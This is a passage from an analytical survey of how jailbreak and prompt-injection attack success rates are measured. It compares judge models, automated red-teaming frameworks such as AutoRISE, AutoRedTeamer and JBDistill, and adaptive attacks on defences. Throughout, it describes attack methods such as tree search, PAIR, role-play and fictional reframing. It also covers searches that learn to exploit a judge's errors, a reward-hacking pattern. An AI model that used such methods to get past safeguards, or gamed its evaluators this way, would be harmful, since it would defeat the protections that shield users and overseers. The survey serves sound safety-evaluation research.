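On the JailbreakBench responses, the old rubric gave more than twice the success rate of the new one, with the same answers and the same three judge models. The new rubric comes much closer to the human labels there. However, it gives nearly the same rate for all three collections, while the human raters found a 13-point difference between the first collection and the other two. A judge that is accurate on average can therefore miss a real difference between two sets of answers.

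### Answers that have already fooled a judge

Most validation sets contain a broad mix of answers, including many that are easy to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* concentrates on harder ones. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench goals, and used StrongREJECT's trained judge to pick out apparent successes. People then rated 6,642 of these answers and found 1,437 of them harmful, or 22 per cent. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

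The researchers next tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was below 60 per cent. HarmBench's classifier was right 45 per cent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unaltered requests and 58 per cent on a larger Gemma model's. Moving the cut-off score did not help much, because the judges often scored harmless answers as high as harmful ones.

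The title's comparison with a coin flip exaggerates how bad judges are in general, because the sample leaves out answers that the first judge rejected. Most of those were plain refusals that any reasonable judge would classify correctly. But a framework that stops at its first apparent success reports an answer that its judge accepted, which is the kind the researchers sampled, so the result is highly relevant to automated rates.

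Best-of-N jailbreaking, which can make thousands of attempts per goal, had the largest drop in ASR when the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of apparent successes that people had confirmed. On a small Gemma model, it went from the highest ASR of the attacks compared to the lowest. This correction suits an attack that stops at its first apparent success. An attack that collects many apparent successes for one goal has a higher chance that at least one is real, so the researchers recommend collecting several. However, false alarms on the same goal may share a cause, so ten apparent successes may not be much better evidence than one.

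Using a panel of judges only partly solves the problem. On some goals, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When three of them misjudged an answer, the fourth's accuracy fell as low as 17 per cent. It would have stayed close to its usual level if their mistakes were unrelated, so these judges evidently share blind spots.

### Searches that learn the judge's errors

An autonomous framework gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, and it can also find which answers the judge wrongly accepts and steer the target towards them. This can happen even if nobody designed the framework to cheat, because a program that keeps whatever scores well will keep false successes along with real ones.

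*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) shows how this happens with an example from outside jailbreaking. An optimiser exploited its judge's bias towards certain keywords by rewriting the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of them. This raised the score without improving the explanations. The judge had agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54.

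A search will not necessarily exploit a flaw in the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers trained models on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They deliberately made one judge accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the result. Models began to exploit this flaw after about 300 accepted samples, but a model that the researchers had not seeded with the behaviour produced only five such answers in 76,800 and never learned to exploit it. A search has to come across an error often enough to learn from it, so frameworks that carry lessons from goal to goal are probably more exposed to judge errors than those that start afresh each time.

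RedTWIZ provides a rough test of this for jailbreaks. Its MRT-Ferret component evolves sets of prompts and keeps those that a guiding judge scores highly. Horal and colleagues tried several guiding judges and scored all the finished prompts with the judges they had chosen for the competition. In three pairs of runs, each tested on three targets, they changed only the guiding judge, from Meta's general-purpose Llama Guard to a model that was also one of the final judges. The ASR rose in eight of the nine comparisons, and the average change across all nine was an increase of 4.4 percentage points.

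Horal and colleagues attribute such gains to a guiding judge that better suits the competition's aims. That is plausible, but prompts that had adapted to the final judge's errors would produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require scoring the prompts with a judge that had guided neither run, or having people read the answers.

### AgenticRed under a second judge

Yuan and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier both to guide AgenticRed's programs, partly through its confidence in each verdict, and to produce the reported ASR. They acknowledge that the classifier sometimes counts harmless answers as successful attacks and that a search could exploit this, so they also scored the attacks with a second judge, StrongREJECT.

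| Target | Attack | ASR, HarmBench classifier | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AgenticRed | 96% | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 36% | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | AgenticRed | 98% | 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 62% | 0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 75% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | AgenticRed | 100% | 0.85 |

The figures of 96 and 58 per cent in the first row are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of goals and the second is an average score. A mean of 0.58 could come from scores of 1 on 58 per cent of goals and 0 on the rest, or from a score of 0.58 on every goal. If only scores above 0.5 count as successes, the ASR would be 58 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second. It could be as low as 16 per cent if 16 per cent of the answers scored 1 and the rest scored exactly 0.5.

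In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the attack success rate (ASR) and the mean score were almost the same, because the rubric judge scored most answers near 0 or 1. For example, DeepInception on Llama 2 had an ASR of 30 per cent and a mean score of 0.28. If AgenticRed's second judge behaved similarly, more than a third of AgenticRed's successes on Llama-2-7B would be in doubt. If it gave many scores near the middle, most of the gap would come from the switch from a rate to a mean score. Publishing the share of answers above the cut-off would settle this.

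The rival attacks' results weaken the case that AgenticRed mainly exploited its judge, because their mean scores are even lower relative to their ASRs than AgenticRed's. PAIR, for example, has an ASR of 75 per cent on Llama-3-8B but a mean score of only 0.12. This comparison is rough because the attacks may have run under different conditions, but AgenticRed also leads by a wide margin under the judge that was not used to guide it.

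Yuan and colleagues also had five people rate 200 pairs of goals and answers, and took the majority vote as the truth. The published statistics imply these counts:

| | Raters found success | Raters found failure |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier found success | 138 | 13 |
| Classifier found failure | 10 | 39 |

The classifier's precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.93. Its specificity, the share of failures it correctly rejected, was 0.75, because it counted as successes 13 of the 52 answers that the raters considered failures. With so few failures in the sample, the true share it wrongly passes could be anywhere from about 15 to 38 per cent. The classifier counted 151 successes in total and the raters 148, so comparing only the totals would have hidden its mistakes, which nearly cancel out.

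Precision is more useful than recall for correcting the success rate of a search. The usual correction for judge error would put AgenticRed's true rate on Llama-2-7B at an impossible 104 per cent, because the framework's recorded 96 per cent is higher than the classifier's recall. This can happen because the search tries again when the judge misses a success, so few misses affect the final rate. False alarms, however, end the search and are counted as successes. If 91 per cent of the recorded successes were real, as in the rated sample, the true rate would be about 88 per cent.

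Although the classifier's specificity in the sample was 0.75, it probably passes fewer than a quarter of all failed attempts, because a search produces many plain refusals, which are probably easier to recognise than the answers in the sample. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their attacks are not artefacts of the judge. This seems right for most of the successes in the sample, but they do not report precision for each target, and it could be lower for those where the attack had to search longest.

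### When human scores are not a check

A paper that reports both automatic and human scores may still have no human check on the automatic ones. In the second tournament of Amazon's competition, RedTWIZ held 200 conversations with each of five defending models. Software that analyses code without running it scored some successes, and human annotators scored others. The rates for the individual attacks give these counts:

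| Defending model | Successes scored by the tool | Successes scored by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | 85 | 10 |
| 4 | 92 | 39 |
| 5 | 25 | 6 |
| All | 287 | 75 |

The accompanying text gives 85 successes scored by people. People apparently scored only successes that the tool had not already counted, since the two columns add up to the attacks' total successes almost everywhere. The zero in the human column for the first model is therefore not evidence that people rejected the tool's 60 successes against it.

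The result depends heavily on the tool, which accounted for 79 per cent of the successes. The second and fifth models look equally safe by the tool's count, but the human annotators added more than three times as many successes against the second as against the fifth.

### When a shared judge is fair

Using one judge for both sides of a comparison removes differences in the definition of success, but not differences in how often the judge errs. Sharing a judge is defensible in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). Its panel of judges misses 16.4 per cent of hazardous answers and flags 37.9 per cent of safe ones. If these error rates applied equally to every model, one that never gave a hazardous answer would still score 37.9 per cent, and a true difference of ten points would show up as about 4.6, but the models would still be ranked correctly. The paper therefore warns against taking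 the rates at face value and grades each system against a fixed reference.

This works only if the judge errs about equally often on every system. It may not, since the classifier's accuracy was 45 per cent on Llama and 58 per cent on Gemma. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, checked two judges against human ratings on five models. Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers. A GPT judge raised far fewer false alarms but agreed less with the raters overall, so neither is the obvious choice for every comparison.

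A shared judge is least fair when a framework that used its verdicts to find attacks is compared with a fixed attack set that did not. Gautam and colleagues used the same panel to steer their search and to score its prompts against older benchmarks. The panel's validation on 1,100 responses from existing collections is reassuring about ordinary answers, but it did not cover attacks that had evolved to satisfy the panel. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes an attack spread over long conversations, also uses one judge for both purposes. Measured against two doctoral students' labels for 300 of its conversations, the judge had a false positive rate of about 12 per cent and a false negative rate of about 15 per cent. The paper estimates the resulting error in the ASR at about 2.5 percentage points either way, but those rates keep the error that small only if the true ASR is between about 35 and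 54 per cent. If no attack had succeeded, the measured ASR would still be about 12 per cent.

Even a judge that took no part in the search can favour a framework that makes many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on any goal, and the judge detects 60 per cent of successes with no false alarms. A fixed set with one try per goal would score 6 per cent, against a true rate of 10 per cent. A search with 50 independent tries per goal would score 95.5 per cent, against a true rate of 99.5 per cent. The judge's misses therefore lower the fixed set's score by 40 per cent of its true value and the search's by only about 4 per cent. False alarms would widen the gap.

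Judge error alone is still unlikely to explain the largest gaps. Adjusting for the precision found in AgenticRed's human check would lower a success rate of 100 per cent to about 91 per cent, far above the 2.4 per cent that OpenAI's test implies for GPT-5.1 Instant. Judge error could account for most of that difference only if AgenticRed's classifier were far less reliable on GPT-5.1 than in the rated sample, or if OpenAI's grader missed most of the real successes.

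## Published comparisons of generated attacks with existing test sets

Two papers compare generated attacks with existing test sets, and both report much higher success rates for the generated attacks. Each team used a single judge to score both groups, but the groups differ in who chose the prompts and how, which explains much of the gap.

### AutoRedTeamer against AIR-Bench

AutoRedTeamer can write its own requests from the name of a risk category, and *AutoRedTeamer* compares these requests with those in AIR-Bench, a benchmark that covers the same categories. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was 21 per cent for AIR-Bench's prompts and 90 per cent for AutoRedTeamer's.

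*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes 314 narrow risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and has 5,694 prompts, about 18 per category. AutoRedTeamer accurately calls these prompts "human-curated", but language models wrote the first drafts, which experts then edited, usually two or three times each. A model also produced one version in an uncommon dialect and another that appeals to an authority, and experts corrected those too. The benchmark is static, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises it for testing models only with single messages. Models therefore drafted both of the prompt sets being compared, but people edited only the AIR-Bench set.

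| | AIR-Bench | AutoRedTeamer | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | 314 | The same 314 | Yes |
| Target | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | Yes |
| Judge | GPT-4o, with instructions for each category | The same | Yes |
| Source of the requests | Models, with expert editing | A model, from the category's name | No |
| Rewording | Dialects and appeals to authority | These and other attacks that keep the meaning | Partly |
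| Tries per test case | One | Up to 20 rounds of revision | No |
| Cases that keep failing | Stay in the set | Make way for new ones modelled on successes | No |

The shared judge is also not fully neutral, because GPT-4o wrote most of the judging instructions from prompts that contained AIR-Bench's own requests. Five of the benchmark's developers checked 1,716 verdicts and found strong agreement, but they checked only answers to AIR-Bench prompts. The judge also has a middle grade for ambiguous answers, and AutoRedTeamer's developers do not say whether they count those as successes.

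Test sets with the same category names can still differ in how difficult their requests are. In AIR-Bench's results for automated decision-making, Claude 3 Sonnet refused more than 90 per cent of requests to decide insurance eligibility, but fewer than 20 per cent of those about housing or employment. A program that writes its own requests can therefore raise its success rate by settling on the ones that models readily answer. AutoRedTeamer checks its requests for relevance and vagueness, but it has no fixed list to keep their difficulty constant.

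Replacing failed cases makes this problem worse if it also removes them from the denominator, which it does according to the published method. The formula divides successes by the number of test cases in the set, and in the pseudocode a replacement overwrites the old case. The developers never mention counting the discarded cases, and the number discarded is unknown. The replacement rule is also unclear, because the text describes replacing cases that consistently fail, while the pseudocode replaces only those that fail the relevance check.

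A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose someone sent 100 AIR-Bench prompts to Llama-3-8B, kept the successes and replaced the failures with fresh prompts of the same kind. Each fresh prompt would have a 21 per cent chance, so after ten rounds the share of successes in the set would be

1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.905

The tester would have matched AutoRedTeamer's 90 per cent after about 431 prompts, with only 21 per cent of them working and no improvement in the attacks. The hardest goals would slow the rise in the success rate on a fixed list, but the tester discards them here.

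This is a worst case, and AutoRedTeamer's real advantage is probably substantial. It revises its prompts instead of just drawing new ones, and on HarmBench, where it could not replace any goals, it still reached 82 per cent on a larger Llama model. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the 69-point rise comes from better attacks.

The comparison shows that a program can write working prompts for 314 categories without human editing. The prompts also seem varied. *AutoRedTeamer* plots prompts so that similar texts sit close together, and its successful prompts spread about as widely as AIR-Bench's and more widely than PAIR's. However, the plot covers only three of the broader categories, and the spread is judged by eye.

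To let others reuse its finished prompts, AutoRedTeamer left out attacks that disguise the text. A good test would send each finished prompt once to a model that wasn't used to create it. AutoRISE ran a similar test.

### How AutoRISE selects its prompts

In the AutoRISE framework, a coding agent rewrites an attack program. Gautam and colleagues ran the framework twice and turned each run into a fixed suite of 200 prompts. For the Standard suite, the agent attacked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3 over 36 rounds. For the Frontier suite, it attacked GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which are much harder to jailbreak, over 150 rounds.

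| | Standard | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts during the run | 1,341 | 5,097 |
| Successes | 579 (43%) | 258 (5%) |
| Prompts kept | 200 | 200 |

A prompt could enter a suite only if at least two of the three judges had rated it a success. Gautam and colleagues removed duplicates, ranked the remaining prompts by how severe the judges had found the answers, and kept the top 200, with at least five for each of eight harm categories. According to the agent's notes, no prompt for sexual content succeeded in the Standard run, so it is unclear how that category got its five. The ranking was far more selective for the Standard suite, which contains about a third of its run's successes, than for the Frontier suite, which contains more than three quarters.

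### Successes that fade on a second try

A prompt that succeeds once may have done so by chance. Suppose a program writes 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are strong and succeed 60 per cent of the time, while 900 are weak and succeed 5 per cent of the time. If the program sends each prompt once, about 60 strong and 45 weak ones succeed. If a tester keeps only these 105 and sends them again, about 36 of the strong prompts and two of the weak ones succeed, so the ASR falls from 100 to 36 per cent.

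This pattern holds generally. A prompt with success chance *p* enters the suite with probability *p*, and then succeeds again with probability *p*. If *m* is the average chance across all the prompts tried and *v* is the variance of those chances, then

expected ASR on the second try = (average of *p*²) / (average of *p*) = *m* + *v*/*m*

When all prompts are equally good, *v* is zero and the suite's success rate drops back to the average of the original pool. Selection helps more when the prompts differ more. In the example, selection raises the rate from 10.5 per cent for the whole pool to 36 per cent for the suite, a real improvement but a much smaller one than the first try showed.

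Gautam and colleagues sent the Frontier prompts again and found that they worked only about 29 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43 per cent on o4-mini. The researchers attribute this to randomness in how the models generate answers. Both rates are still far above the 5 per cent average for the whole run, partly because the attack program improved as the run went on. The suite therefore contains many prompts that are better than most of those the program tried, even though a single success was weak evidence for any one of them.

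The Frontier suite's overall ASR was lower still, at 12.2 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 26.8 per cent on o4-mini, probably because the agent had developed a different attack for each model and neither worked well on the other. If four in ten prompts were meant for GPT-5.4 and six in ten for o4-mini, the replay rates would give overall rates of about 12 and 26 per cent, very close to the published ones.

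These overall rates are averages of three new runs, so they exclude the lucky first successes that got prompts into the suite. They varied by only about one or two points between runs, because a prompt that failed on one run was usually offset by another that succeeded. Gautam and colleagues thus avoided the most serious error, publishing the rate from the selection stage. But new runs on the same models do not remove the advantage of having chosen prompts that suit those models.

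### The baselines

Gautam and colleagues compared their suites with eight others. The last column gives the average ASR on five models that they did not attack during either run: GPT-4.1-mini, Phi-4-mini, Kimi-K2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2.

| Test set | Type | Held-out ASR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Request list | 1.6% |
| StrongREJECT | Request list | 3.0% |
| JailbreakBench | Request list | 3.2% |
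| HarmBench | Request list | 5.6% |
| TeleAI-Safety | Machine-generated attacks | 8.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo-R | Machine-generated, adapted to each target | 13.6% |
| WildJailbreak | Human tactics, combined by a machine | 22.3% |
| JBDistill-Bench | Machine-generated, selected for success | 23.0% |
| AutoRISE-Frontier | Machine-generated, selected for success | 35.7% |
| AutoRISE-Standard | Machine-generated, selected for success | 40.0% |

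Half of the baselines are request lists, so beating them shows only that jailbreaks work better than asking.

None of the baselines compared with AutoRISE is a collection of finished jailbreaks that people wrote. WildJailbreak is the closest, because its developers used a program to collect tactics that people had devised and combine them with harmful requests. It scored less than one point below the strongest baseline, JBDistill-Bench, which is also machine-generated. AutoRISE's headline lead of 17 points is therefore a lead over other automated attacks.

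According to the main text, Gautam and colleagues sent all baseline prompts to the targets unchanged, but according to the appendix, they ran AutoDAN-Turbo-R separately against each target, which gave it an advantage over the fixed sets. They allowed it only two rounds of optimisation per goal to save money, whereas its inventors used 150. Its 13.6 per cent success rate is therefore not the rate of a fixed set, and it is not a fair measure of what the method can do.

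Each baseline also has its own goals, while AutoRISE's agent could choose what to ask for. In the Standard run, no attack worked until the agent described the harm categories in softer, fictional terms. But the judges later rejected a series of dark stories as harmless, so the agent had to ask for practical detail again. Some of AutoRISE's lead may still come from requests that models are more willing to answer.

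### Development targets and held-out models

The Standard suite's average ASR was 80.5 per cent on the four models the agent attacked while developing it and 40.0 per cent on the five held-out models. The table gives averages for several groups of models, calculated from the published rates.

| Models | Standard | Frontier | JBDistill-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard's four development targets | 80.5% | 44.8% | 40.5% |
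| Frontier's two development targets | 3.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% |
| All five held-out models | 40.0% | 35.7% | 23.0% |
| Grok 4, Kimi-K2.5 and Phi-4-mini | 36.3% | 42.2% | 25.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 and Phi-4-mini | 44.0% | 41.0% | 33.1% |

Part of the Standard suite's drop from 80.5 to 40.0 per cent occurred because the held-out models are harder to attack, not because of overfitting. The ASR of JBDistill-Bench, which was built without any of these models, also fell, from 40.5 to 23.0 per cent. The Standard suite's lead shrank from 40 points to 17, but its ASR was still 1.7 times JBDistill-Bench's, down from 2.0 times. A good part of its advantage therefore carries over to new models.

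Most of the Standard suite's remaining lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of the development target GPT-4.1. On that model, the Standard suite had an attack success rate of 88 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for JBDistill-Bench. Without it, the average lead falls to 8.5 points. The Standard suite did slightly worse than JBDistill-Bench on Kimi-K2.5, and on Grok 4 it reached 21 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent for WildJailbreak.

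The choice of held-out models also changes which of the two AutoRISE suites looks stronger. Standard has the higher average success rate across all five, but Frontier has the higher average across the three that Gautam and colleagues use to assess transfer between model families. They suggest that well-defended targets forced the agent to find attacks on more general weaknesses. This is plausible, but Grok 4 belongs to the same family as Grok 3, one of Standard's development targets, and Standard leads again if Grok 4 is also left out. The rates for individual models are more informative than any of these averages, because Standard's range from 3 to 88 per cent, while Frontier's stay between 40 and 45 per cent on every held-out model except GPT-5.2.

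The paper's other headline result, an improvement of up to 16 points on frontier models, comes from o4-mini, which was a development target. GPT-5.2 is the only frontier model held out from both runs. The Frontier suite succeeded against it 8.5 per cent of the time and the best baseline 1.4 per cent, a lead of about seven points.

Gautam and colleagues could fairly reply that AutoRISE is supposed to find attacks that work. A developer who wants to fix a model's weaknesses has little use for failed prompts, so selecting the successes is right for that purpose. The results are impressive by this standard. The two runs cost \$116 in total, and the suites beat every baseline on average on models the agent had never attacked.

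The best evidence for the search itself comes from a separate experiment that used no selected suite. Three versions of the agent each attacked GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds, with the same starting techniques, judges and time limit. Over the last 13 rounds, the version that could adjust only numerical settings averaged an ASR of 46 per cent. The version that could also write new prompt templates averaged 64 per cent, and the one that could rewrite the whole attack program averaged 79 per cent. Each version ran only once, against a single target, but the gaps are large.

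In the Standard suite run, about 90 per cent of the agent's successes used role-play, planted examples or hypothetical framing, all among the nine known techniques the researchers had supplied. As with AutoRedTeamer, much of the success came from applying human ideas more effectively. On the harder Frontier targets, those techniques had success rates of only 1 to 2 per cent, and the agent had to add two others.

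### Turning generated attacks into a benchmark

The strongest baseline in the AutoRISE comparison came from JBDistill, a method designed to combine the strengths of automated attacks and fixed benchmarks. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran existing automated attacks against four small open models, using 200 HarmBench goals, and pooled the resulting prompts. They then selected 500 prompts, mainly by how many of the four models each one had jailbroken, and sent the same 500 to every model they tested.

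This fixes several weaknesses of running a framework separately on each target. Every model receives the same prompts and the same number of tries, other researchers can repeat the test, and the search runs only once. Luck also affects selection less than in AutoRISE, where one success was enough. If the results on the four models were independent, a prompt with a 5 per cent chance on each would succeed on all four once in 160,000 times, while one with a 60 per cent chance would do so 13 per cent of the time.

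Zhang and colleagues tested the single-message version on ten held-out models. The table's third column shows the average share of HarmBench's 200 goals that at least one prompt achieved. The last column shows how many of the 45 pairs of models had ASRs whose 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap.

| Prompts | ASR | Goals achieved | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 18.4% | 34 |
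| "Do Anything Now" templates | 27.4% | 42.1% | 34 |
| WildJailbreak | 63.2% | Different goals | 39 |
| JBDistill, random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 66.7% | 39 |
| JBDistill, most successful prompts | 81.8% | 66.9% | 32 |
| JBDistill, best prompts for each goal | 73.3% | 85.4% | 38 |

Random prompts from the automated pool did worse than WildJailbreak's combinations of human tactics. JBDistill outperformed WildJailbreak only after selection, which added almost 29 points to its ASR. Because the two sets use different requests, the comparison does not isolate the difference between human and automated attacks. It does show that selection can raise a success rate by more than the 17-point lead AutoRISE reports.

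Selecting the most successful prompts raised the share of goals achieved only from 66.7 to 66.9 per cent. This method chose more prompts for easy goals and left out more than a fifth of the goals. It also made the benchmark worse at distinguishing between models, as happens when attacks nearly always succeed. Choosing the best prompts for each goal gave a lower ASR but achieved far more goals and distinguished six more pairs of models. The set with the highest ASR is therefore not the best benchmark for comparing models.

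Zhang and colleagues also checked whether their benchmark favoured relatives of the models used to build it. When they rebuilt it without the two Llama models, the ASR on a larger Llama model fell from 93.8 to 93.6 per cent. Removing the Gemma model changed the ASRs of two other Gemma models by less than two percentage points. They then built a new benchmark with none of the original prompts. It ranked the ten models in nearly the same order, with about four of the 45 pairs reversed. This is reassuring, although some of the models are easy to rank because their ASRs are far apart. For example, one Llama model with a special defence had an ASR of 7 per cent.

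Zhang and colleagues stress that a frozen benchmark does not replace manual or automated red teaming. Such a benchmark also becomes less effective against newer models. In their wider test of 13 models, including GPT-4o, JBDistill-Bench had an ASR above 60 per cent on every model. In the later AutoRISE comparison, its ASR was 36.2 per cent on GPT-4o and only 1.2 per cent on GPT-5.2. The GPT-4o figures may differ because of the judge, the model version or the choice of prompts, but the rate on GPT-5.2 leaves little room to detect further improvement.

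JBDistill addresses ageing by rerunning its process with newer models and attacks, which takes little human work. The rebuilt benchmark contains different prompts, so its attack success rates are not comparable with the old benchmark's. To find out whether models have become safer, a tester also has to run the older models on the new prompts.

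## Fixed and adaptive attacks against the same systems

AutoRISE's prompts had different goals from the test sets in its comparison. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes a campaign that avoids this problem by applying fixed and adaptive attacks to the same list of goals, with one panel judging the results. The tree-search and template rates already quoted for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from this campaign.

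### Four kinds of attack on 7,826 goals

Franco used HackAgent, an open-source toolkit from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, to attack Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. The 7,826 goals cover ten categories of harm. Each of six fixed templates changes every goal in the same way, for instance by encoding it or placing it in a stock role-play. In persuasive rewriting, a language model rewords each goal once without seeing the target's answers. PAIR and tree search revise their prompts based on the target's answers. Five judge models from different companies reviewed the apparent successes, and a success counted only if at least four agreed.

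| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| PAIR | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | Not run |
| Persuasive rewriting | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Six fixed templates | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |

Tree search achieved between eight and 48 times as many goals as the templates against Opus 4.8, and at least 23 times as many against Fable 5. The success rates on Opus 4.8, 8.52 per cent for the search and 0.17 per cent for the templates, are not directly comparable. The search's rate is the share of goals achieved, however many responses each search drew, while the templates' rate is the share of successful attempts, with six attempts for each goal. The templates' rate per goal depends on how many of their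 successes fell on the same goals, which Franco does not report. If all 80 successes fell on different goals, the templates achieved 1.02 per cent of the goals. If the successes fell on as few goals as possible, up to six on each, the templates achieved 14 goals, or 0.18 per cent.

The search also had more tries per goal. It ran for up to three levels, writing three new prompts from each prompt and keeping the best four for the next level, so a search that starts from one prompt can write up to 24 prompts (3 + 9 + 12). With 24 tries per goal and the same success rate per try, the templates would have produced about 320 successes. Even if each success were for a different goal, they would cover only 4.1 per cent of the goals, and the search would still have achieved at least twice as many.

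The gap between tree search and the templates varies widely by topic. On Opus 4.8, tree search achieved 117 goals in criminal and economic harm, where the templates had three successes. In cybersecurity, tree search achieved 83 goals and the templates had 21 successes, so its advantage there could be as small as fourfold. Franco gives no success rate for the unaltered goals, so the templates may even have done worse than direct requests, as HarmBench's templates did on GPT-4 Turbo.

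Feedback from the target explains only part of tree search's advantage. Persuasive rewriting and the templates both get one response per prompt and don't use it to revise the attack, yet on Opus 4.8 persuasive rewriting succeeded about 18 times as often as the templates. The difference is that a model wrote each persuasive prompt for a particular goal. More than half of tree search's successes on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step, before the attacking model had seen an answer. Franco counts 247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. These totals differ from those in the results table and seem to come from an earlier round of judging.

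### What the panel rejected

During each attack, one scoring model flagged apparent successes, and the panel reviewed only those. On Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 54.4 per cent of tree search's apparent successes but only 15.5 per cent of PAIR's. The confirmed counts imply that the scoring model had flagged successes on about 16 per cent of the goals for tree search and about 49 per cent for PAIR. Without the panel, PAIR would have appeared to succeed about three times as often as tree search, but its final rate was slightly lower. PAIR could draw up to 96 responses per goal, in eight parallel chains of 12 rounds, so the scoring model had many chances to make a mistake.

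This procedure probably understates what the searches could achieve. A search stops at its first apparent success, and if the panel later rejects that answer, the goal counts as a failure even though the search had attempts left. The templates are unaffected because each makes only one attempt. The panel's voting rule also affects the measured rates. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* put the best search's rate on Opus 4.8 at about 11 per cent, instead of 8.5, in a first version with three judges and a simple majority.

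### Changes between the rounds

Comparisons between attacks on one model are more reliable than comparisons between models, because the attacks on Fable 5.1 came some months later and used a newer attacking model. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of persuasive rewriting rose from 0.42 to 7.63 per cent, and some of that rise could come from the better attacker. Franco points out that a better attacker should not make a model look safer, yet tree search's success rate on child-safety goals fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent. This suggests that the models themselves differ. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show by how much, but Franco has not done so.

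The PAIR campaigns are also incomplete. A software fault stopped the one against Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 subcategories, and Franco abandoned the one against Fable 5.1 because of its cost. Running the missing goals could raise or lower PAIR's 4.70 per cent success rate on Fable 5. Franco calls that rate a lower bound, but only the number of successes is one.

The missing goals also distort the ranking of the two searches. On Fable 5, tree search has a higher success rate than PAIR (5.02 against 4.70 per cent), but its rate includes categories that PAIR never reached. In the four categories that both attacks completed, PAIR achieved 158 goals and tree search achieved 121.

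### Defences under fixed and adaptive attack

Researchers also compare the two kinds of attack when they test defences, such as filters that screen what a model reads. Many of these tests concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user wants something that the model should refuse, whereas in a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for an innocent user. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction. Software can often check this directly, for instance by looking at whether the agent sent a certain email, so judge errors matter less than in jailbreak tests.

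In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change how an agent's instructions and data appear in its prompt. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the fixed attacks supplied with the benchmark succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against these two defences, but an automated search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent with adaptive attacks.

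The results for jailbreak defences were similar. On HarmBench, adaptive attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model on harmful examples, and 96 to 98 per cent of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt. They succeeded less often, 71 per cent of the time, against PIGuard, a filter for prompt injections. The rate also depends on what the attacker knows. Against the MELON defence, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time with no knowledge of how the defence worked and 95 per cent with full knowledge.

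These gaps are large partly because Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and did not limit its computing power. They warn that the rates may not be comparable across defences because they followed each original paper's test procedure. Several of the low fixed-attack rates also come from those papers rather than new tests. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching give a cleaner comparison because the same team ran both kinds of attack on the same benchmark. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand, so false successes cannot account for the results.

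### A smaller gap with a control

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap. They tested seven defences on the small open model Qwen3-4B with five fixed and six adaptive attacks. Averaged over the seven defences, the success rate of the strongest attack against each was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding rate was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks than for fixed ones.

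| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Strongest fixed | Strongest adaptive | Average fixed | Average adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 29.1% | 28.3% |
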